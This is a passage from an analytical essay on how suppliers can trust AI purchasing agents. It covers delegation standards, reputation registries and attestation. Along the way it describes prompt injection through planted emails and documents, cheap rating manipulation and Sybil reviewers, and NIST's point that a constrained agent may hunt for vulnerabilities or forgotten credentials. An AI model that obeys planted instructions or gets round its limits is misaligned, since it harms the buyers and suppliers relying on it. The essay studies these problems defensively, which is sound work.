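A mandate is only useful if a person really signed it. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports from a conference of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, where Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov said that a passkey or password alone can't show whether a person or their agent gave an approval. iProov has released open-source software that requests evidence an agent can't supply, such as a live face. The FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to give agents authenticators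 tied to their users' identities, but NIST said in August that this work was still in its early phases.

### What is standard and what is a proposal

A buyer and supplier could build most of the bracket delegation from finished standards. OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, token exchange and DPoP were all published before the current interest in agents. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, lets a program request permission to spend a particular amount at a particular place, instead of choosing from a fixed list of broad permissions.

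Other parts are unfinished. NIST lists two of them as emerging. One is the work of the IETF's WIMSE group on identifying running software across different systems, and the other is the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which covers one form of exchange between identity systems. Transaction Tokens, which would carry the limits on a request through a chain of programs, are also still in development. IETF working groups have adopted these, so they have some backing, but their details can change. An individual draft has much less standing, because anyone can submit one to the IETF. It expires after six months unless somebody renews it. A vendor that advertises support for "an IETF draft" may be referring to its own proposal.

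Record-keeping is at an earlier stage. At the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, a session called AUDIT covered how to trace what agents do under delegated authority. The IETF agenda listed it as a "BoF", a meeting to test whether there is enough interest to start a working group. The chairs allowed no presentations of solutions and set aside half an hour to discuss the scope and a possible charter.

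In the US, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems, is trying to assemble these pieces. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments between February and April on a possible project. It raised basic questions, such as how to limit an agent to the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how an agent might convey what it intends. Biometric Update reported that the centre received around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. Galluzzo said that more respondents favoured extending existing standards than replacing them.

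The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for records that the agent can't alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide.

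It is less clear how much this will help the supplier. Booth and colleagues focused on agents inside an enterprise, where the owner has more control, and left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first effort. The centre has since added consumer uses. An agent that belongs to a known business customer doesn't fit neatly into either group.

### The part of the instruction that will not compile

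Most of the employee's original instruction converts easily into fields that a computer can check. The usual supplier can be recorded as an account number, $45,000 as a limit, and a delivery time over six weeks as a condition for asking her. But she also wrote that the brackets were "for the spring build". No obvious field captures that purpose, although the drawing and the quantity both depend on it.

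South and colleagues recognise this problem and separate limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks. Formal permission languages work well for resources, which can be listed, but poorly for open-ended tasks. Ordinary language can describe a task, but it is too ambiguous to enforce on its own. For example, what counts as "sensitive data" depends on who is reading.

South and colleagues propose having a language model translate the instruction into formal rules, which the user then corrects and approves. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in its financial folders, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". That seems useful, but if there is also a folder called "budget2024", the user has to notice that a rule is missing, which is harder than spotting a wrong one. They left the evaluation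 of how reliably models make these translations to future work.

Many systems have no rule to translate. NIST says that broad permissions based on a person's role remain a problem even at companies that have moved to modern standards. If the supplier's software recognises only "may place orders", it can't enforce a limit on drawing revisions, although the buyer can still enforce that limit before issuing a token. A reader commenting on NIST's post raised the more basic objection that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

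Defenders can accept that and still think narrow authority is worth having. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity technology, compares prompt injection to the fake faces that people hold up to face-recognition cameras. Engineers expect some of these attacks to succeed, so they use several layers of protection. Even when an injection changes an agent's reasoning, a well-built limit restricts what the agent can do next. That protects the refund, but it doesn't stop the agent from ordering the wrong brackets, because the agent has permission to place that order. NIST also concedes that an agent with strict limits may try to get around them by looking for vulnerabilities or forgotten credentials.

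### Asking a person

South and colleagues suggest that the system ask someone for permission to use any resource that the rules neither allow nor forbid. They also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people grant permission without a proper review. NIST compares prompt fatigue to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person taps "approve" to stop the requests.

Forrest said that some people now have over a hundred agents working for them. If each of a hundred agents asks five questions a day and each answer takes thirty seconds, a person spends more than four hours a day answering them.

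US officials disagree about how much human oversight AI agents need. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insists that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies have the staff to involve someone at every step. He prefers to limit agents' privileges tightly, monitor them continuously and have them report back afterwards.

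The defenders' best reply is that the agent should ask for approval less often and cover more in each request. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions at the start. The employee could approve the supplier, drawing, quantity and price together, and be asked again only if one of them changes. This should work well for routine orders, but it works less well when the agent learns something partway through that makes the plan wrong, which is often when its flexibility is most useful.

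### Exposing the person behind the agent

Detailed delegations also reveal private information about the user. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) contrasts someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instructions reveal far more than the visits do. If different services can also recognise the same agent or user, they could combine their information.

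Flanagan thinks that knowing who was involved could help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. But she argues that different purposes need different information, and that some don't need an identity. A service can confirm that an agent is authorised to take an action without learning who authorised it, as in Blaze and colleagues' voting example.

South and colleagues offer two partial remedies. A person can have separate credentials for work and private life, and some credentials let the holder reveal only the facts a service needs. The supplier could learn that an authorised purchasing employee approved the order, but only the buyer would know her name, which it could look up if there were a dispute.

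That arrangement is sensible between two companies with a contract, but it works less well when the supplier suspects the buyer itself, because the buyer then decides whether to reveal the evidence. Private individuals have more to lose from exposure and usually have no company to protect them. The detailed records that make it easier to assign blame are also the ones Flanagan worries about, and better cryptography can only partly resolve that conflict.

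### Whether the limits can be fine enough

The view depends on people being able to specify authority in enough detail that further judgement is rarely needed. This is plausible for the price list and the refund, because each is a single action that a company can allow, forbid or refer to a named person. Orders for custom parts are a harder test of whether authority can be specified this way.

A useful trial would follow several hundred purchases between companies. Employees would write limits for their agents beforehand, and the agents would try to place the orders. Researchers would count the orders that passed every check but weren't what the buyer wanted, and the legitimate orders that the limits blocked or sent to a person. They would need both counts because tightening the limits should reduce the first and increase the second. They should also add up the money involved, since one bad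 order for $40,000 matters more than fifty unnecessary questions.

The suppliers should record how often they still wanted to telephone the buyer about an order that had passed the checks. If they rarely did, and those orders rarely went wrong, the defenders of identity and delegated authority would have a strong case. Some of the emails in the trial should come from people paid to act as attackers, because limits that catch honest mistakes may not stop a thief who knows them.

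## The case for judging an agent by its record

Even when a buyer sets narrow limits on its agent, the supplier still has to guess whether the buyer wants a particular order within those limits. A record of the agent's earlier orders would help. If a purchasing agent has placed 300 orders with other suppliers and the buyer accepted and paid for all of them, the supplier has some reason to expect the buyer to accept and pay for the next one.

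Strangers already trade on the basis of each other's records. An eBay buyer sends money to someone she will never meet because earlier buyers have reported on the seller and the seller would lose future sales by cheating her. Luis Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu studied the histories of eBay sellers and found in 2010 that a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating. But sellers about to leave the site received more complaints than usual.

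A record also covers problems the supplier cannot investigate. If the agent misreads a drawing or follows instructions in a planted email, the likely result is a refused delivery or an unpaid invoice, which somebody notices. So the supplier can learn how often an agent's orders go wrong without finding out why.

### One record, several thresholds

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, separates reputation from trust. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation can therefore fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. The framework is written for someone choosing an agent to do some work, but the distinction applies equally to a supplier deciding whether to accept an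 agent's order.

The supplier can express its threshold as a number. Suppose it earns $4,000 on a good order for custom brackets and loses $30,000 if the buyer rejects them. It breaks even when the chance of rejection is 4,000 ÷ 34,000, or about 12%, so it should want a record that gives it good reason to believe the chance is lower. It might share its price list with an agent that has no record.

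Tomašev and colleagues would also let reputation determine how much freedom an agent gets. Agents with little trust would face caps on the value of transactions and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong record would work with minimal intervention. This saves money on checking and gives the agent's operator a reason to behave well, because a bad record would reduce future earnings.

### A public register of agents

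ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping such a history on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share so that no single company can rewrite it. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and has three registries.

In the identity registry, each agent is a numbered token that points to a registration file. The file describes the agent and can list endpoints, the addresses where other software can reach it. Owners can transfer these tokens, so somebody could presumably buy an agent with good ratings and put it to a different use.

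The reputation registry holds clients' ratings of agents. Each rating is a number with two tags that describe what it measures, such as "uptime", and can link to a file containing proof of payment. The registry's code rejects ratings from the agent's registered owner and operators but accepts them from anyone else. A client can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible.

The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a checker might repeat the work with a deposit at risk, or supply a cryptographic proof that the agent ran a computation correctly. The designers meant people to use ratings for low-stakes tasks and these stronger checks for high-stakes ones. They also warned that fake reviewers could easily distort an average of all ratings, and left it to others to build better scores.

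In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what people had put in these registries. They collected every identity and reputation event on three blockchains, from the standard's launch on each to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files and related payments. They found no working validation registry on any of the three, so their results cover only identities and ratings.

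| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service endpoint | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with any rating left after removing flagged ones | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |
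| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents appear to be placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no registration file. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues counted the endpoints that the files declare, although their abstract calls them "live", so the share of agents that would answer a message could be even lower.

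The ratings are also hard to compare. Some people who used the tag "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be very good or terrible. Others entered an agent's revenue in dollars in the same field.

The registry's own summary is a plain average, and the code allows enormous numbers. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to any target t, an attacker needs just one rating, with the value

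(n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. A cap of 100 would prevent that, but an attacker could still submit extra perfect scores. Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents with ratings that seemed to be out of 100, the median agent needed a single perfect score to reach an average of 90.

On Base, that costs about a quarter of a cent. Among agents there to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received $0.70. An attack is cheap even compared with 70 cents, but such small sums also limit what we can learn from the study about reputation in general. Nobody has much reason to write a careful review of a 70-cent service, but a supplier that loses $30,000 on a batch of brackets would probably write one.

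### Finding the fake reviewers

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities, which are multiple identities that one party secretly controls. A new blockchain address normally needs currency to pay fees before it can do anything, so they traced each reviewer's address back to the one that first funded it, then to that address's first funder, and so on. If several reviewers' trails led back to the same address, on one blockchain or across all three, they treated those reviewers as a possible coordinated group.

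This method could link unrelated people. It excludes funders that are smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, but cryptocurrency exchanges commonly pay out from ordinary addresses. Unless an analyst filters out those addresses, two strangers who bought their first currency at the same exchange could look like one person. A company that gives its users a little currency to get started would create the same false link, and longer trails make such coincidences more likely.

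It could also miss fakes, since a careful attacker can fund each address from a different exchange account. Excluding smart contracts leaves another gap. Xiong and colleagues needed extra tracing to find one operator on Base that funded 80 addresses through a contract. Each address gave ten perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of them never did anything again.

The reviewers' behaviour supports many of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Most of their ratings were exactly 70. Twenty independent customers would be unlikely to rate agents this way.

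But coordinated ratings aren't necessarily meant to promote an agent. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points, which looks like promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, they had lowered the median agent's score by about 9 points, which might be sabotage or the work of an automated scoring tool.

Even if many of the flags were mistaken, the case against using these ratings would hold. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. During the study period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base made no payments of the kind that agents there usually accept. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, are enthusiastic about using blockchains for agents, but they caution that a blockchain can't establish whether an agent's reasoning is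 correct or its information is true. Similarly, it can show that nobody has changed a review but not whether the review is true.

### When a good name is worth spending

Even if every rating were honest, reputation would not deter someone who could cheat, drop the name and come back under another. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If new names are free, any newcomer might be a known cheat, so people have to treat all newcomers, including honest ones, with some suspicion until they have proved themselves, much as a supplier asks a new customer to pay in advance.

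Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, add that an agent's reputation determines how much people entrust to it. A better reputation is worth protecting because it brings more future business, but it also puts more money within reach of whoever controls the agent. In their model, the controller decides in each period whether to serve customers honestly or to take what it can and start again.

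The model is simplest when reputations change extremely slowly. Let v be the value of business that customers entrust to the agent in each period, f the fee it earns on that business, and θ the share it could steal. Restarting costs R, and a dollar in the next period is worth β dollars today. The operator may also have to post a stake, a deposit worth a fraction s of the business, which it forfeits if it cheats. Each staked dollar costs a per period because the operator can't use it elsewhere. Cheating pays when

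(θ − s)v − R + βW > (f − as)v ÷ (1 − β),

where W is the value of carrying on under the new name. The right-hand side is the value of staying honest indefinitely.

This example uses illustrative values from Gatta and colleagues, converted into dollars. Customers entrust $100,000 to the agent in each period. It earns a fee of 6% and could steal 70%. A restart costs $5,000, the new identity would attract only $1,000 of business per period, and β is 0.9. Honesty is worth $6,000 ÷ 0.1 = $60,000. Cheating brings in $70,000, less $5,000 for the restart, plus $540 for the new identity's future business. That comes to $65,540, so the controller does better by cheating. The table changes one value at a time, except in the last row, which combines less business with a free restart.

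| Case | Value of honesty | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of business, restart costs $5,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |
| Only $30,000 of business | $18,000 | $16,540 |
| Restart costs $11,000 | $60,000 | $59,540 |
| 10% stake, at a cost of 3 cents per staked dollar per period | $57,000 | $55,513 |
| $30,000 of business, free restart | $18,000 | $27,300 |

With these numbers, an agent has a reason to stay honest only while it handles less than $44,600 per period. It could therefore behave perfectly until its reputation is good enough, then steal. The eBay sellers who drew more complaints just before leaving may have been doing this, although some could have been failing at the job.

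More patience would remove the temptation to steal. If β were 0.95, perhaps because customers came more often, honesty would be worth $120,000.

When a restart is free, the controller can steal again under each new identity, and in this example cheating is profitable at every level of business. The model's restart cost includes rebuilding a reputation as well as any fee for a new name. That makes Xiong and colleagues' findings more worrying, because someone who can buy a perfect rating for a quarter of a cent may be able to rebuild one for almost nothing.

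A stake immediately reduces what a thief keeps, before future customers react, but it also makes honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake never makes cheating worthwhile where it wasn't before, at least in the slow-moving version and as long as honest work remains profitable. They also find that honest agents put less effort into quality as the stake rises, so they recommend setting it only as high as needed to prevent cheating.

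All of this is theory, and it leaves someone else to decide whether misconduct occurred before anyone loses a stake. That may be easy if the agent disappears with the money, but it is harder if the buyer insists that its agent ordered the wrong brackets by accident. The slow-moving version also assumes that a new identity never recovers its business, which makes restarting look worse than it would be in a market where reputations grow quickly.

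### What a clean record can show

Even when nobody is cheating, a short record without failures proves less than people tend to think. If an agent fails with probability p each time, and its actions are independent and comparable, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the record must be long enough to make that chance 5% or less:

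(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 20 orders takes 59 successful orders without a failure. If one order fails, it takes 93 orders in total. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 orders without a failure, which would be more than 57 years of weekly orders.

The supplier breaks even at a failure rate of about 12%, and 24 clean orders are enough to show that the rate is below that. A busy purchasing agent might place 24 orders in a month, but the rated agents on Base averaged 4.3 ratings each. Four perfect ratings, even if all are honest, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

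It is harder to tell whether an agent's actions are independent and comparable. Its software can change overnight while its name and key stay the same. If an agent has 59 clean orders but its vendor replaced the model after the fiftieth, only nine come from the current model, and they show only that its failure rate is below about 28%. The other 50 are still of some use if the two models are similar, but the supplier would have to know how similar.

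An agent's performance on easy tasks may not predict its performance on hard ones. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A reputation can also become inflated without any intention to deceive. A purchasing agent that has reordered standard bolts 500 times will have an impressive record, but it may never have had to notice that an engineer revised a drawing.

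Attackers are a more serious problem because they choose when to strike. A thief would save a planted email for something like the $40,000 refund, so the agent's successes when nobody was attacking it don't show what it will do under attack. If the same trick works on every copy of the agent, hundreds of copies with clean records could fail in the same week.

It isn't always clear whether a record reflects the agent or the person instructing it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that an agent could be blamed for faithfully carrying out a malicious person's instructions. They want audits to distinguish an agent's mistakes from the bad instructions it was given. Without that distinction, a supplier might avoid good software because of one dishonest customer, or trust a dishonest customer because it uses good software.

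### Better records

People who favour reputation can answer most of these objections by being stricter about what goes into a record. Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that somebody can verify. Asking reviewers to declare a payment isn't enough, because nobody checks what they enter. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of ratings that claimed a payment proof, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

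Real payments are harder to fake, but a person who runs both a buyer and a seller can pay himself and lose only the fees. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by giving each buyer its own set of ratings. They start with the providers a buyer already uses and follow payment records outwards to other buyers and providers. One method treats the links like pipes with limited capacity. Payments between fake accounts don't widen the pipe from the buyer's trusted network to those accounts.

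Researchers at Circle used records of 66 million agent transactions to simulate attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers. Manipulating a rating cost an attacker 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. Circle issues the digital dollar that many agents use for payments, so it has an interest in payment records being useful. The transactions were worth only $6.1 million in total, about 9 cents each, and a defence that costs an attacker a fifth of what someone spends on such small purchases would not protect a $40,000 order.

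For larger amounts, it makes sense to limit the loss as well as improve the rating. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a score that is the same for everyone sets no maximum, so an agent that bases payment decisions directly on it could put any amount at risk. It proposes a network in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, so that creating more fake identities doesn't increase what honest agents stand to lose. A supplier's credit limit caps losses in a similar way. The need for a cap also suggests a change to Tomašev and colleagues' plan to give reputable agents more freedom. A good record can justify fewer checks on orders of the usual size, but if the limit rises automatically with the record, it will eventually be high enough to make cheating profitable.

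Attaching the record to a named firm makes it harder to start again under a new name. A manufacturer with a factory, employees and bank loans can't easily abandon its name over $40,000, and the supplier may also have a contract or insurance to fall back on. Somebody who registered a company last week could abandon it more easily, because registering another would cost little. The supplier should therefore consider how much the firm would lose along with its name, not just whether it has one.

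A supplier could also ask for separate records for each software version and type of task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, so an agent might hold one specifically for translating legal documents. This deals with the problem of the bolts and the brackets, but it makes each record shorter. An agent with 300 clean orders has shown a failure rate below 1%. If those orders are divided evenly among five software versions and three types of task, each combination has only 20, enough to show a rate below about 14%. The supplier would also need some proof of which version it was dealing with.

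### Certificates

Independent certification can provide more evidence without waiting for customers to supply it. A testing laboratory could give an agent 2,995 purchasing tasks in a few days, including many with outdated drawings and planted emails. It could repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model. A new agent would also have test results to show before its first sale, which would ease the burden that honest newcomers bear because names are easy to replace.

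Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent with a current safety certification could have standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they want permission for each task and, where appropriate, a person's approval. Limiting the role of certificates in this way seems sensible, because a laboratory can test only the attacks it knows about, and a vendor that knows the test can build an agent to pass it. The buyer may also give the agent different instructions and tools from those used in the laboratory.

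The certifier's incentives also matter. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. An agent certificate could mislead in the same way if vendors pay for it and can choose the easiest certifier. A supplier would want to know which version the laboratory tested, on what tasks, how often it failed, and whether the laboratory loses anything when an agent it approved causes damage.

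### Whether records predict conduct

One discouraging finding comes from Xiong and colleagues, who compared the ratings of agents that claimed to be registered on two blockchains. They found no significant correlation between the two sets of ratings, either for the 159 agents on both BNB Smart Chain and Base or for the 28 on both Ethereum and Base. If ratings measured an agent's quality, an agent that scored well on one chain should tend to score well on the other. However, the reviewers often rated different qualities, and nearly all of the scores on BNB Smart Chain were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare. The result is therefore a reason to doubt these particular ratings more than the idea of keeping records.

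Purchasing platforms and large suppliers could run a better test with data they already hold. They would take each agent's record as of a certain date, then count rejected deliveries, unpaid invoices and disputed orders over the following year. A record is useful if agents with better ones later fail less often at tasks of similar size and difficulty. It must also improve on predictions based on the buyer's name and credit history, since those are easier to get.

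The test would need roughly 1,100 orders in each group, a large but achievable number, to reliably detect a difference between failure rates of 2% and 4%. The researchers should analyse orders before and after a model change separately, and check whether agents with long clean records fail more often when the order is unusually big. They would also have to email simulated attacks to some of the agents, with the owners' permission, because they could not learn from a year without attacks whether a good record predicts resistance to one.

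## The case for checking and limiting each action

A good record doesn't show whether somebody planted an email in the buyer's inbox this morning. More sceptical people think the supplier should plan as though somebody might have. It would ask for evidence about each request and arrange its own side of the deal to limit what it could lose by acting on a bad one, which would also reduce how much it needs to know about the agent.

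### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the grounds that one agent may have for relying on another into six.

| Basis | What the supplier relies on | Example for the bracket order |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | A certificate that names the buyer |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | An agent card that lists purchasing as a skill |
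| Proof | Evidence the supplier can check | A signed report of which model the agent is running |
| Stake | Money the agent's side loses if it misbehaves | A deposit |
| Reputation | Other people's experience of the agent | 300 orders that the buyer accepted and paid for |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | A ceiling on orders the supplier accepts automatically |

Identity and delegation rest mainly on briefs, and ratings are a form of reputation. Hu and Rong would use briefs and reputation to find partners and decide whom to check more closely, but not to waive checks on actions that could do serious harm. They want proof and stake for those actions, and constraints on every agent. Their reason is that language models are easy to influence, whatever an agent's record or certificates.

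Their maxim is "start trustless, then relax", and they would require more evidence when the possible harm is greater. Looking up public information would need almost none. A small order that the supplier could cancel would need a signed request and a receipt. For the $40,000 order, they would want attestation or a similar proof, permissions that expire quickly, and a stake or insurance that matches the worst loss. Where lives are at risk, they would add redundant approvals and human oversight. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the registry standard, follows the same principle.

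Hu and Rong compare designs but did not test their scheme. They describe constraint as a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it, which is largely why it appeals to a supplier that knows little about the agent.

### Checking what the agent is running

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model. Attestation could expose this by providing signed evidence about which software was running when the agent sent its request.

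Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that each organisation run its own certificate authority and exchange public keys with its partners, with no higher body vouching for them all. The check on the buyer's agent would go like this:

1. The buyer's certificate authority writes the agent's approved configuration into its identity token. This consists of the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
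2. With each request, the computer that hosts the agent sends a signed report of the model, tools and prompt it is using now.
3. The supplier compares the report with the token and refuses the request if they differ.

The supplier sees only the prompt's fingerprint, so it can confirm that the buyer approved the prompt but not whether the prompt is any good. This is still useful, because if an agent has 50 clean orders on one model and nine on its successor, the supplier can now tell which model handled each order.

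The threat model, the list of dangers the design considers, includes outsiders, dishonest insiders, stolen certificates, replayed requests, prompt injection, colluding agents, and tampering with models, tools or prompts. But the report in step 2 comes from the buyer's computer, and anyone who controls that computer can run one model and report another. The check therefore catches unauthorised changes on an honest buyer's computer but does little against a dishonest buyer.

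Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation of eight organisations, but the attacks involved only two of them. They ran 14 attacks on five language models, mostly small or old. They worded each attack five ways and repeated it three times. A panel of language models judged whether each attack had been stopped. Some attacks failed even without defences because the model refused to cooperate.

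| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped with all checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces a tool | 79% | 100% |
| A document contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the attack changes something that the software compares with a list. Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the values in the totals from how the checks work. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share that was stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

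A more serious limitation is that the simulation left out the step the supplier needs, which is checking the caller's report. Everything ran in one program, which checked the configuration of the agent receiving the request, without a signed report. Nguyen and Husain released a separate software package in which the receiver does check the caller's report, but they did not test it against attacks. So nobody has yet measured how well a supplier could use it.

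Hidden instructions in a document work the same way as the planted email, and the checks made no difference to this attack. The agent was running the approved model with the approved prompt, and it still did what the attacker wanted. As Hu and Rong put it, "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". Two models never resisted this attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time, so an attested model name might help a supplier that knows how each model performs under attack.

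### Moving the check into hardware

A special chip can make the report harder to fake. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, closed areas of a processor that protect the code and data inside even from the machine's owner. The chip takes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash, and the supplier checks the signature with a key that the manufacturer or cloud provider publishes. The supplier also sends a new random number for the chip to include in what it signs, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

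In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) adds the agent's action to that signed report. He argues that an ordinary action log is written by the same software that is under suspicion. In his experiment, the checks caught a changed model fingerprint, an out-of-date report and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. He used an emulated chip and a stand-in for the model, so he showed that the messages fit together but not that real hardware is secure. He also concedes that hardware moves the problem, since the supplier now has to trust the chip maker and whoever checks the reports.

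Many agents send text to a model company over the internet and get text back, rather than running their own model. A chip in the buyer's computer can show which service the agent's program called, but not what the service ran. *VET Your Agent* (2025) concludes that trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs and repeating the work are each insufficient for such agents, partly because the model companies would have to change their systems.

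A different approach is to check the agent's behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a design for agents on high-performance computing clusters that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it is authorised to do. This is closer to what the supplier wants to know, but someone has to observe the actions, and the supplier sees only those that reach its own systems.

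### When the buyer's word is not enough

It would be wasteful to demand outside evidence for everything. Li and Xia offer a test with three conditions, which they apply to one particular claim at a time:

- The claim's validity depends on evidence or authority that more than one trust domain controls.
- Somebody has to rely on it without letting the party that makes the claim also control all the evidence for it.
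- People must still be able to check or dispute it after a revocation, a failure or a disagreement.

If all three hold, the parties need a shared way to exchange and check evidence. This doesn't have to be a central service or a blockchain.

The claim that the agent had authority to order 800 brackets meets all three conditions. The buyer controls the delegation and the supplier controls the record of the order, the supplier has to act on the claim, and either side may dispute it later. If the agent orders from the buyer's own machine shop, the claim fails the test because the buyer can settle it alone with its own logs. Li and Xia give the borderline example of an outside auditor who sees only part of a log. Whether a claim passes the test in that case depends on the purpose of the audit and how much assurance it needs.

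Passing the test doesn't make a claim true. It only identifies a claim for which the buyer's signature should not be the sole evidence.

### The order in an evidence record

For these claims, Li and Xia propose a record made up of a manifest and signed statements from different parties. The manifest identifies the parties, the action, the purpose of the record, and where to check status or raise a dispute. It is never edited, and any correction is made in a new version that refers to the old one. Each party can add signed statements but cannot overwrite anyone else's, so disagreements stay visible.

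Suppose the supplier accepts the bracket order at 10:04 on 3 March and the buyer revokes the delegation a minute later. That afternoon the two companies' logs turn out to disagree. The record might contain these statements:

| Time | Signed by | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Buyer's identity system | This agent may order 800 brackets for up to $40,000 until 10:15 |
| 10:04:05 | Buyer's agent | Order for 800 brackets to drawing revision D at $40,000 |
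| 10:04:07 | Buyer's status service | The delegation is valid |
| 10:04:08 | Supplier's ordering system | Order accepted |
| 10:05:00 | Buyer's identity system | Delegation withdrawn from 10:05:00 |
| 14:30:00 | Buyer's agent platform | A spending rule blocked the order at 10:03, and the agent sent nothing |
| 14:50:00 | Supplier | Challenge to the 14:30 statement, with the signed order attached |

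The supplier can show that somebody with the agent's key signed an order. This contradicts the buyer's 14:30 statement, so either the buyer's log is wrong or somebody else was using the key, and the record is not enough to tell which.

It can also show that the delegation was valid at 10:04:07, because the buyer's own status service signed a response confirming this. Li and Xia insist on checking status at the time of the event. A query that afternoon would correctly return "withdrawn", but that has no bearing on whether the agent had authority that morning.

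The supplier has weaker evidence for the time of its own acceptance. The time 10:04:08 comes from the supplier's clock and carries the supplier's signature, so the buyer could reasonably suspect that the supplier accepted the order at 10:20 and backdated it. To prevent this, the ordering system could send its acceptance immediately and get a signed receipt from the buyer. Without a receipt from before 10:05, the supplier can't prove that it accepted the order before the revocation.

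Under the sample delegation, an order stands if the supplier accepted it before a withdrawal. But the buyer may discover that a thief copied the key at 9:50 and issue a new withdrawal backdated to 9:50. The sample rule doesn't cover backdated withdrawals, so the companies would need another rule for stolen keys.

The record doesn't show whether the employee wanted these brackets, whether revision D was the right drawing, or whether an email had redirected the agent. If the companies can't agree on who pays, the decision goes to whoever the contract or the law appoints. Until then, Li and Xia want the record to show the dispute as unresolved.

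The evidence record is an untested design, though Li and Xia describe how to evaluate one, for example by giving it a false report with a valid signature alongside independent evidence that contradicts it.

### Limits the supplier sets for itself

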